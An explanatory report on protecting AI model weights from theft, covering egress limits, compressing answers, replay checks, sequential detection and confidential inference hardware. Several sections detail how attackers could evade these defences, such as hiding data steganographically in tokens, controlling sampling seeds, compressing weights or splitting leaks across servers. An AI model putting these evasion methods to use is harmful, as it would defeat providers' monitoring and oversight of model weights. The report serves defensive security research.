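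A factory can also put a server in the building and let many robots share it. Signals then travel metres instead of thousands of kilometres, and the robots don't have to carry the processors. But unless the model's developer owns the server, the weights are on someone else's machine. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) develops the shared-server approach and runs the part of the model that interprets images separately from the part that generates movements, much as DeepSeek separates prefill from decode.

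### Who holds the robot's weights

Google DeepMind gave up some control over the weights when it moved the model onto robots, but it limited the risk by choosing who could have a copy. Both generations of On-Device went only to "trusted testers", developers Google selects from those who apply. Google DeepMind's *Safari SDK*, the software kit for these models, lets testers download a checkpoint, a saved set of weights, after fine-tuning it for their own robot. If a tester leaked that file, Google couldn't disable the copy remotely, as it could with a hosted model.

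Google also put a less valuable model at risk. On-Device is based on Gemma, a family of models whose weights Google already publishes. A thief would gain the robotics training, which has some value, but not the weights of the larger Gemini models. Google keeps the stronger reasoning model, ER 2, out of reach by providing it through an API, which customers can use without any particular hardware (Google DeepMind, 2026).

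Running the model locally also shifts more responsibility for safety to developers. On-Device lacked the full system's reasoning layer, so Google recommended that developers connect it to the Gemini Live API, a hosted service that checks for unsafe requests. With that connection, the robot needs the network again, at least for those checks. ER 2 can also stop a robot when a person comes too close, but if the model runs in a data centre, the stop signal depends on the network. For On-Device 2, Google DeepMind recommends adding local controllers for collisions, balance and force, along with safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware.

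### Live speech and generated worlds

Live speech has a time limit similar to that of robot control. Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed conversations in ten languages in 2009 and found that people typically begin to reply about 200 milliseconds after the other person stops. A network round trip across the Atlantic would take 60 milliseconds of that, leaving 140 for a hosted model to recognise that the speaker has finished and begin its answer.

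OpenAI came fairly close in May 2024 with GPT-4o, which processes sound directly. OpenAI reported that it responded in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best. The company's earlier voice mode used one model to transcribe the speech, another to write the answer and a third to read it aloud. With GPT-4 writing the answer, this took 5.4 seconds on average. Most of that delay came from the models, so a closer data centre would hardly have helped.

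A voice model can generate speech faster than a loudspeaker plays it, so the user's phone stores the next second or two of sound and keeps playing through short network outages. If the user interrupts, the phone can stop playing without waiting for the data centre. Network delay therefore matters mainly at the start of each turn.

A system that generates interactive video can do much less of its work in advance. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world that a user can walk around in, at 24 frames per second and 720p resolution, so a new frame is due every 42 milliseconds. An ordinary film can load minutes in advance, but each frame in Genie 3 depends on which way the user turns. Frames generated in advance would be wrong as soon as the user did something unexpected.

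A system can show 24 frames per second and still react to the user half a second late, just as a robot can carry out 50 commands per second based on an old image. A common rule in interface design, popularised by Jakob Nielsen, is that a response within 100 milliseconds feels immediate. If the network round trip takes 60 milliseconds, only 40 remain to read the controls and to generate, compress and display a frame, which is less than the interval between two frames at Genie 3's frame rate. A provider that wants a generated world to feel immediate therefore needs data centres much closer to its users than a text service does.

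A late command to a robot can break something or hurt someone, which is more serious than the annoyance of a late frame in a generated world. A robot therefore needs local safeguards even when its average delay is as short as a voice assistant's.

### How much data leaves the data centre

Robots send a lot of data to the model and need little back. The π0 set-up in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* has three cameras, each producing images of 224 by 224 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, one set comes to about 450 kilobytes before compression, or 1.8 megabytes per second at four sets a second. Each action consists of 14 numbers. At four bytes per number and 50 actions per second, the reply is only 2.8 kilobytes per second. (Gemini Robotics sends the backbone's output to the decoder instead of finished actions, so its figure may differ.)

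Generated video reverses this. The user sends a few key presses and receives a continuous stream of pictures. At 5 megabits per second, a reasonable rate for high-definition video, one stream running all day carries:

5 Mbit/s ÷ 8 × 86,400 s = 54,000 MB, or 54 GB

About 19 such streams together carry a terabyte a day. The table compares these streams with other kinds of output, assuming 20 tokens per second for text and 32 kilobits per second for compressed speech. The figures exclude the addressing data that networks add.

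| Output | Data per second | Data per day, running constantly | Streams needed to carry 1 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 80 bytes | 7 MB | About 145,000 |
| Robot actions | 2.8 kB | 242 MB | About 4,100 |
| Speech | 4 kB | 346 MB | About 2,900 |
| Video | 625 kB | 54 GB | About 19 |

A single video stream would take twelve and a half days to carry 671 gigabytes, the size of DeepSeek-V3's weights, while a single text conversation at 20 tokens per second would take about 266 years. DeepSeek's whole text service sent out about 671 gigabytes in a day, but thirteen people watching generated video around the clock would receive more in the same time.

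Anthropic's limits on outbound data are based on the idea that the theft of model weights can be detected by measuring how much data leaves the building. Serving video makes this harder. On machines that output only text, an extra 671 gigabytes would stand out unless the service were very large. On machines that serve a thousand video streams, the same theft would add just over 1% to the 54 terabytes that leave every day. A provider can keep its language models on separate machines with a low limit, but the video model's weights have to stay on machines that send out a lot of data.

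## Anthropic's limits on outbound data

Anthropic introduced its limits on outbound data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company's safety policy prescribed stricter precautions for more dangerous models, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Opus 4 was the first model it released under ASL-3. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, though it hadn't established that the model needed ASL-3. The company's filters for such requests don't work if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere, so ASL-3 requires protections against theft as well as misuse.

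### The ASL-3 security measures

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of more than 100 security controls, most of which are established practice at other companies. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission expires automatically, so a thief who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights. Company computers run only software on an allowlist of approved programs, which blocks less sophisticated malware.

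Limits on outbound data, or egress limits, are more unusual. They restrict how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and gave no figure for them. It said introducing them had already forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems. It expects to lower them over time until even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. It also said it may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

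ASL-3 covers politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state-sponsored campaigns that attack many targets indiscriminately. It also covers Anthropic's own employees, except those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It leaves out states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. The list resembles RAND's SL3. Egress limits would be most useful against the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out, because they are the most likely to get past the other defences and take control of a server.

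Anthropic has since reorganised the policy around a public roadmap and regular risk reports. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February 2026 and covers the ASLs in an appendix. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists sabotage and manipulation of models as security problems alongside theft. Its first Risk Report, also from February 2026, includes a section on notable security controls.

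### Large weights and small answers

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had made the case for egress limits a year earlier in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He pointed out that model weights are far larger than most secrets, such as emails or passwords. Weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, while the answers that customers receive are short pieces of text. If a provider caps outbound data at roughly what its customers need, a thief needs a long time to get the weights out, even with complete control of the servers.

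A cap is also easier to trust than most security software. The device that enforces it only has to count bytes, so it can be simple and sit outside the servers that an attacker might control. Greenblatt suggested splitting the signal in the outgoing cable and having several independent devices count the bytes. Some designs for the most secure data centres build the cap into the physical connection.

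How low the cap can be depends on how much text the model writes. Greenblatt expected a company's best model to write about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has weights, or perhaps somewhat more. He reasoned that a company spending far more on running a model than on training it would do better to train a stronger one. He also noted that models read many more tokens than they write, and the tokens they read don't have to leave the building.

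DeepSeek's figures don't fit this estimate. Its service generated 168 billion tokens in a day, so in four days it would generate as many tokens as V3 has weights. A day's output takes up about 672 GB, almost the same as the weights. A cap on the whole service can't be lower than this output without cutting off customers, so a thief who could use the entire allowance would need one day to copy the weights out. In practice the cap has to be higher to leave room for busy periods, which would make the theft faster.

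The ratio seems similar for larger companies. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post about a paper by Roy Rinberg, Nicholas Carlini and others, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. A commenter on the post suggests that each data centre outputs 1 to 10 terabytes a day and that a leading model's weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes. The commenter cites Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". If these outsiders' estimates are right, a thief would again need about a day to extract the weights.

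A cap on each server, or node, helps much more if the attacker controls only one. DeepSeek had about 227 nodes in use, so each node's share of the output was about 3 GB a day. At that rate, an attacker would need one day to send out a full copy of the model using every node, but about 227 days using a single node. If the whole allowance is split among only the decode nodes, the roughly 131 that generate the answers, a single node would need about 131 days.

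An attacker who used the whole allowance would also have to replace every customer's answer with stolen data, which customers would notice immediately. With only 1% of the traffic, the theft would take 100 days. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of theft: those that finish before anyone can react, those that take days or weeks and give staff a chance to intervene, and those so slow that the model is out of date by the end. A cap on the whole service makes the first kind much harder, but slowing an attacker to the third takes additional measures.

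### Compressing the answers

A provider can lower the cap without cutting off customers by compressing the model's answers before sending them out. Greenblatt's design has an inner data centre that holds the valuable model and an outer one that handles customer requests. Both have a copy of a weaker model trained to imitate the valuable one. The outer data centre sends the customer's prompt to the inner one, which generates the answer, compresses it using the weaker model and sends it back. The outer data centre uses its copy of the weaker model to restore the exact text.

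This works because the weak model can predict most of the answer. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the inner data centre only has to send enough information to correct its predictions. With arithmetic coding, a token to which the weak model gave probability *p* takes up about log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and about 0.1 bits for 93%. The University of Washington's *Meet LLMc* (2025) describes a simpler method, which ranks the possible tokens by probability and stores the rank of the correct one, usually a small number.

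Compression shrinks legitimate answers but doesn't help a thief send out model weights, because a model that predicts text can't predict another model's weights. The outer data centre is easier to attack, so the weak model there should be one whose theft would do the provider little harm, such as an older model or one with open weights.

Fabien Roger tested the idea for Greenblatt with Pythia, a family of small research models, and compressed answers to less than 1 bit per token. Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits per token but thought this would take further measures, such as training the valuable model to write more predictably. The table applies these figures to DeepSeek's traffic.

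| Size of a token | Data leaving per day | Time to send out 671 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes (ordinary text) | 672 GB | 1 day |
| 2 bytes (token numbers) | 336 GB | 2 days |
| 1 bit (about what Roger achieved) | 21 GB | 32 days |
| 0.1 bits (Greenblatt's hope) | 2.1 GB | 320 days |

Roger's models always chose the most likely token, which makes answers easier to predict. Commercial models usually choose with some randomness, so the inner data centre would have to send more data to convey those choices. Greenblatt proposes that the outer data centre supply the random numbers, so that it already has them when it restores the text.

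Greenblatt also imagined a future GPT-6 writing a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, which would come to about 10 terabytes at 0.1 bits per token. He assumed the weights would take up 100 terabytes, ten times as much. Reported sizes are far smaller. The commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* cites Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion weights for xAI's Grok 4, or 1.5 to 3 terabytes. For a model of that size, the books would take up at least three times as much data as the weights.

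Streaming makes compression harder. Ten tokens at 0.1 bits each amount to a single bit, while the addressing data on an ordinary internet message takes up at least 40 bytes. Greenblatt suggests combining ten tokens for each of 128 customers into one message, in a purpose-built format. At DeepSeek's speed, each customer would then see new text every half second, which is a minor delay. Running the weak model also costs money. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues, who studied using language models to compress databases, complain of the models' "painfully low inference speed". That matters less here because the weak model is much cheaper to run than the model that writes the answer.

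The provider can also send out less text. It can keep discarded drafts inside the inner data centre, as well as a model's reasoning if customers don't need to see it. Its researchers can work on computers next to the inner data centre instead of downloading results to their laptops.

Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that the whole approach would cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that it would be a useful defence even if it couldn't guarantee that. He noted that he was not a security expert.

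### Replaying answers to find hidden data

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes checking outgoing text with a small language model and flagging any to which the model assigns a low probability. Karvonen calculated that if only 1 GB a day could leave without passing the filter, stealing GPT-4's weights, which he put at 2 terabytes, would take 2,000 days. But as Rinberg and colleagues point out, a capable attacker who controls a server can use steganography to hide the data in text that looks like a normal answer and still looks probable to the filter.

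They propose checking whether the model would have written a given answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which a computer always generates the same sequence. If the provider runs the same model again with the same prompt and seed, it should get nearly the same answer.

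The provider therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate verification server with a trusted copy of the model checks a random sample. The server runs the prompt and the logged answer through prefill together, which gives the probabilities at every position in one pass, and then works out which token the seed should have selected at each position. Rinberg and colleagues state that prefill typically processes tokens three to ten times as fast as decode, so checking an answer takes much less computing time than writing it.

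Honest replays don't match perfectly. Computers round numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, which changes with the number of requests a GPU is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. The resulting texts had only one continuation at about 95% of points. With Llama 3.1 8B on their own machines, the figure was 99.8%.

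The verification server has to tolerate these differences, so the attacker can hide a little information in the choice of tokens. At a position where the server would accept *n* tokens, the attacker can convey at most log₂(*n*) bits, which is zero if only one token is acceptable. Adding this up over an answer gives an upper limit on what can leak undetected, whatever method the attacker uses.

Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They took 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and had each model write up to 500 tokens per prompt. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B from the Chinese company Alibaba, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the theoretical capacity without detection. This would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, so in their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200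 days instead of about one.

Two figures in the paper need correcting. The abstract gives the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the system flags as dangerous, as 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. The second is almost certainly right, since *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter without getting caught?*, an online discussion of the work, also gives about 0.01%. The example also assumes "1000Gb" of traffic per day. "Gb" means gigabits, and at that rate a terabyte would take eight days to send, so the one-day figure is correct only if the unit is gigabytes.

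At DeepSeek's traffic volume, the result would mean a delay of about a year. Each token, chosen from a vocabulary of about 130,000, can convey at most 17 bits. At 0.5% of that, 168 billion tokens a day could carry about 1.8 GB. This assumes that DeepSeek's replays would match as well as Qwen's did. Compressing answers to 0.1 bits per token would give a similar delay. Using both methods wouldn't multiply their effects, because each sets a separate cap and the smaller cap applies. Compression has the advantage that its cap holds even if nobody detects the attacker.

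Slowing the theft also makes it more expensive if the attacker has to pay for the answers. Sending out a terabyte would take about 450 billion tokens and cost $11 million at $25 per million tokens, according to a corrected version of a commenter's estimate in the same discussion. The commenter estimated 57 billion tokens and $1.4 million, but counted a terabyte as one trillion bits instead of eight trillion. A 200-fold slowdown would raise the corrected cost to more than $2 billion. Training a comparable model would probably cost less.

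### What the replay method has to trust

The limit holds only if several parts of the system are beyond the attacker's reach:

- The verification server runs the correct code and can't itself send out the weights.
- The log contains every answer exactly as it left, and nobody can change it afterwards.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the provider will check.
- The attacker can't choose or influence the random numbers.
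- No data leaves by other means, such as the timing of messages.

An attacker who has taken over the main servers might well take over the verification server too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on isolated hardware, under a different team, with code from before the break-in. Protecting it is easier than protecting the main servers because it doesn't have to be fast and has little to send out. It also doesn't have to check every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

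The paper is inconsistent about whether outside attackers can choose the random seed. Its threat model allows this, but its detailed list of assumptions rules it out, and the paper recommends that providers not let customers set seeds. Preventing attackers from choosing the seed is safer, because an attacker who can keep trying seeds until one produces a convenient answer can pass information without altering anything.

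The tests also differ from how companies serve models in 2026. Rinberg and colleagues tried prompts of up to 12,000 tokens and found that the method worked slightly worse on longer prompts. A typical coding agent sends prompts more than ten times that long. The tests also didn't cover speculative decoding, some versions of which allow more than one acceptable token and would let the attacker hide more data.

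### Adding up evidence from many answers

Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token is too high for an automatic alarm. About 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flagged token, and checking all of DeepSeek's output would produce about 17 million flags a day. If the provider raises the threshold, a patient attacker can stay below it.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this problem by combining weak evidence from many answers. (Keri Warr works at Anthropic and was also an author of the earlier paper.) Their system looks for mismatches that rounding errors don't easily explain, where the token that the seed selected was well ahead of the next candidate. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after every answer:

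new score = old score × (1 + λ(*A* − *q*))

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ determines how strongly each answer counts. The system sets λ before it reads the answer.

Suppose that 20% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch and λ is 2.5. Each suspicious answer then triples the score, and every other answer halves it. The average multiplier for honest traffic is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If an attack raises the share of suspicious answers to 60%, the score typically passes 200 after about 14 answers.

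The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. For honest traffic, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that their estimate of *q* is too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. The full system keeps seven scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and uses their average.

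The guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and hardware are the same as when the provider measured *q*. A provider would have to measure *q* again after a software update or a change in what customers ask. It also has to be sure that nobody had compromised the server during the first measurement.

The results depend heavily on whether the attacker knows the seed. Against an attacker who couldn't see it, the system raised the alarm in every simulated run on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it never raised a false alarm. An attacker who knows the seed can alter only tokens where a rounding error could plausibly explain the change. The table shows the fastest such leak tested on each model.

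| Model | Hidden bits per token | Runs detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models are divided into experts, like DeepSeek-V3. Their honest answers contained three to four times as many mismatched tokens, which makes an attacker's changes harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to attribute the difference to the architecture. Still, it is a bad sign for providers with models of this type. The earlier paper's best-known result also came from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

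They also tested the earlier method with a simple rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. This raised false alarms in at least 98% of honest runs and missed the attacker who couldn't see the seed. The comparison is a little unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who deliberately left open how a provider should combine flags, but it shows that no one can act on their scores alone.

The leaks that escape detection are slow. At 0.03 bits per token, copying V3's weights through all of DeepSeek's traffic would take nearly three years. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, and an attacker who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights from somewhere less secure could use the key to decrypt it.

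### Compressed weights, many servers and other exits

All these delays apply only if the thief sends the weights at full size. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, found that attackers could shrink weights up to 16 times with little loss, cutting the time needed for a theft from months to days. A thief can use compression that would be too slow for everyday use, because the weights only have to be unpacked once. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied the problem further in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

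Sixteenfold compression would cut the one-day theft of V3 to an hour and a half, and the 227-day theft through a single node to two weeks. The effect on V3 may be smaller, since such studies usually start from weights stored at two bytes each and DeepSeek already uses one. Greenblatt expected compression of this kind and regarded it as a constant factor that a lower cap could offset. He is right, but a factor of 16 is four doublings, which would cancel about half the doublings he hoped to gain by compressing answers. A provider that relies on egress limits should calculate them for the compressed size.

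An attacker can also spread the theft over many servers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. Caps on individual servers hardly slow this down, so the provider also needs a cap for the whole data centre. To make the stolen pieces harder to assemble, Greenblatt suggests that the provider regularly change the order of the units in each layer, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Pieces copied before and after a change don't fit together unless the attacker works out how the order changed.

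A cap on customer traffic doesn't stop weights from leaving by other routes. A dishonest employee with valid credentials might copy them from backups or development machines, a danger that Anthropic's two-person rule directly addresses. Outbound limits also need exceptions for ordinary work, because a storage server has to send out the complete weights whenever the company starts up a new machine. Anthropic requires partners who run its models to apply equivalent controls, but its list of examples doesn't mention egress limits.

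Services that generate images or video need much higher caps than text services. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured network traffic on two small servers to see whether outsiders could tell a model's training from its use. Generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. Sustained around the clock, that rate would total 60 GB a day, about 20 times the text output of a DeepSeek node. Video produced less traffic because each clip took so long to compute. Karvonen suggests compressing images and sound with weak models, as Greenblatt does with text, but reports no test of this.

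Greenblatt points out that an attacker who controls the servers could use the model without stealing its weights. They could run it on those servers, without the provider's filters or monitoring, and send out only the answers. He considers this much less harmful than theft because the provider can end it by regaining control of its machines. But the answers are no larger than those sent to customers, so an egress limit would not stop them.

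## Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design for confidential inference

Egress limits don't stop an intruder from reading the weights on the servers themselves. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, published *Confidential Inference Systems*, which sets out a general design meant to keep weights and prompts unreadable even to someone who controls a server's operating system. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) explains how the company was adapting the design for its own servers.

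### Why a model needs readable data

Encryption works well for data that is only being stored or sent, but a processor running a model needs the real values of the weights and the prompt, because it multiplies numbers that represent the prompt by the weights. On an ordinary server, the weights, the prompt and the answer are therefore readable in memory while the model runs, and anyone with administrator access can copy them.

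Homomorphic encryption, which calculates with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would solve this, but it is far too slow. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, put its overhead at up to 10,000 times normal computation. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that generates about 0.2 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take more than 40 minutes.

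Confidential computing uses hardware instead. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the rest of the computer can't read. It is often a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that it never reveals to the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines. The processor also disables debugging tools, which could expose what the software is doing. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which software is running inside.

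### From starting the machine to returning the answer

Before any of this starts, the model's owner encrypts the weights, puts them in ordinary cloud storage and gives the decryption key to a key service, a program that decides who may have it. The rest of the process has seven steps:

1. The server starts an isolated machine containing a small program called the loader. The loader holds no secrets, so anyone can be allowed to inspect it.
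2. As the isolated machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of its software. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one.
3. The loader creates a public key, which others can use to encrypt messages to it, and a private key, which it needs to decrypt them. The hardware signs a document containing the hashes and the public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with the loader's public key and sends it over.
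5. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the chips that run the model.
6. The user's software checks an attestation too, then encrypts the prompt so that only the loader can read it.
7. The model writes the answer, and the loader encrypts it before it leaves the isolated machine.

The public key has to be part of the signed document. Otherwise an attacker between the two sides could pass on a genuine attestation, substitute their own public key and read everything sent in reply.

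The key service is an obvious target. The most convenient choice is the cloud company's standard key service, with a rule that lets only the approved loader use the key. But an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can edit the rule. The model's owner can avoid this by running a key service on its own hardware or inside the isolated machine, although both are harder to build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report as requiring the key service to run inside the isolated machine for SL4 and SL5. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

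The list of approved software must also be kept up to date. If the key service still accepts an old version of the loader with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version, wait for it to obtain the key, and then exploit the flaw.

A matching hash shows that the software is the approved version, but not that the approved version is safe. People have to review the source code and confirm that the finished program was built from it, because an attacker who controls the machine that compiles it could add malicious code. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file.

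Anthropic's adaptation keeps the trusted part small. Most of its serving software runs outside the isolated machine, where engineers can change it often without affecting security. That software interacts with the loader as if it were an AI chip. The loader accepts encrypted data and runs only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, which means several engineers have reviewed them.

### Protecting weights and protecting users' data

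The design has two aims, protecting model weights and protecting user prompts, and a provider can adopt either alone. To protect weights, the model's owner has to be sure that only approved software gets the key. Anthropic can check that itself, because it writes the software and runs the key service. To protect prompts, the provider has to convince the user, who may want protection from the provider as well as from hackers.

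In Anthropic's adaptation, the prompt is readable in two places and the weights in only one. One of the places where the prompt is readable is the API server, which decrypts each request, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again before passing it on. Anthropic describes this server's security as equally important but doesn't cover it in the post. The table shows whom each side has to trust under this arrangement.

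| Part of the system | To protect the weights, Anthropic trusts | To protect a prompt, the user trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation and attestation | The hardware makers | The hardware makers |
| Loader | Its own code review and build system | Anthropic, unless outsiders can inspect the code and reproduce the build |
| Key service | The staff who can change its rules | Anthropic, unless somebody independent runs one |
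| API server | Nobody, since it never receives the weights | Anthropic |
| Building and hypervisor | The company that runs the data centre | The company that runs the data centre |

The last row is a compromise. Encrypted memory should protect against a malicious hypervisor and some physical attacks, but in 2025 Anthropic considered the technology for sharing such memory with AI chips too immature, so it relied on its computing suppliers to guard against both. It was also exploring ways for other parties to validate the code and run their own key services, which would give users a check that Anthropic doesn't control.

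The loader could also enforce rules about how the model is used. Anthropic mentions adding another egress limit there, or making the loader refuse to run without a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests. With the signature requirement, an intruder who controlled the ordinary servers could send the loader only requests that the classifier had approved.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

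A processor's memory encryption doesn't cover the GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory. The two exchange data over a connection called PCIe, and someone who controls the server can watch or alter what crosses it. With the H100, Nvidia introduced a confidential mode in which the processor and the GPU agree on secret keys at start-up and encrypt the data they send over the connection.

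The GPU then has to decrypt the data to work on them. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, though Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does. *OpenPcc* claims that the H100 does too. Chrapek and colleagues' account seems more reliable because it fits with *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which examines the H100's confidential mode closely and describes a protected region that outsiders can't access, where data are unencrypted. Reading that memory directly would require opening the chip's packaging, which would probably destroy the chip.

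Nvidia has published little about how the mode works, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of it by intercepting messages between its parts. They found that the contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted but some information about the commands wasn't. Someone who controlled the server could often infer what type of command the processor was sending, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. This is much less serious than reading the weights, and the researchers reported it to Nvidia, but it suggests that outsiders can't yet be very confident about what else the mode leaks.

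Large models bring a further problem, because they need many GPUs that constantly exchange data. The H100's fast direct link to other GPUs, NVLink, is unencrypted, so confidential traffic has to go through the processor. Between separate confidential machines, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without confidential mode. DeepSeek's design assumes 50 gigabytes per second, which allows each user at most about 67 tokens per second. At 3, the same calculation gives:

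67 × 3 ÷ 50 ≈ 4 tokens per second

That is barely as fast as a person reads. Copying the 700-megabyte cache of a 10,000-token contract from a prefill machine to a decode machine would take about 230 milliseconds instead of 14.

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, which removes the problem within one server. Traffic between servers is still difficult, and the main study of Blackwell's confidential mode did not measure it.

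### How much speed it costs

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, compared the same rented H100 set-up with and without confidential mode. They work at Anonym, which belongs to the browser maker Mozilla, so they have no GPUs to sell. Total output fell by 15.0% with Mistral-7B, a small model, and by 17.5% with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the loss by the slower rate. Those are the right figures for how much extra capacity a provider would need to make up the loss.)

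The paper also reports that the time to first token rose by 22% and 28% in confidential mode, but those figures come from an overloaded server. The test sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, but the same set-up completed only about 1.5 per second in a separate test. Even without confidential mode, the first token took nearly five minutes to arrive, almost all of it spent queueing. In a more realistic test that kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the typical request took 12% to 16% longer with Mistral-7B and about 9% longer with Qwen3. These figures exclude one level of traffic at which only the confidential server had reached its limit.

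Other researchers found smaller losses. Chrapek and colleagues, whose study Intel partly supported, measured losses of 4% to 8% on an H100 with Llama 2 7B. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the loss shrinks as prompts and batches grow, on both the H100 and the newer H200.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains much of this variation. For each token, the processor sends the GPU a long series of small jobs, and encrypting the commands adds at least 12 microseconds to each job. In a synthetic test with about 181 jobs per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When the researchers recorded the whole series in advance and submitted it as one job, the slowdown dropped to 4%. The extra time per job doesn't depend on how many answers the GPU is generating, so a large batch spreads it over more text.

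With well-tuned software, confidential inference reduced the throughput of a model with 229 billion weights by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, where more data crosses the encrypted links. With standard software, the loss was 30% to 40% in some set-ups. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in reporting small losses, but their explanation is specific enough for others to test. A large provider already tunes its serving software heavily, so the slowdown on a single server probably isn't what holds confidential inference back.

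### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It uses many of the same methods as Anthropic's design, but its main purpose is to prove to users how Apple treats their data.

In PCC, the user's own device checks the server software. Apple publishes that software in a public log that it can add to but not secretly rewrite. The device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log, so if Apple ran a special version on a few servers, it would have to publish that version or the device wouldn't send them requests. The servers are supposed to delete the request after answering it.

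Requests also pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. An attacker who breaks into one server therefore can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it, and would see only the requests that happen to reach it.

PCC still depends heavily on Apple, which designs the chips, runs the servers and issues the certificates that the attestations rely on. *OpenPcc* describes this dependence as PCC's central weakness. Researchers can inspect the published software, but Apple has released only part of the source code, so they can't rebuild all of the software and check that it matches what Apple published.

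### OpenPcc

OpenPcc is an attempt to offer similar protection on hardware anyone can buy. Its prototype runs Llama 3 8B on an Intel processor and one H100. Intel's attestation service checks evidence from both chips and signs a single statement covering them, so Intel vouches for the hardware rather than the company running the model. The user's software checks the signature, the reported state of the hardware and the server's public key before sending anything.

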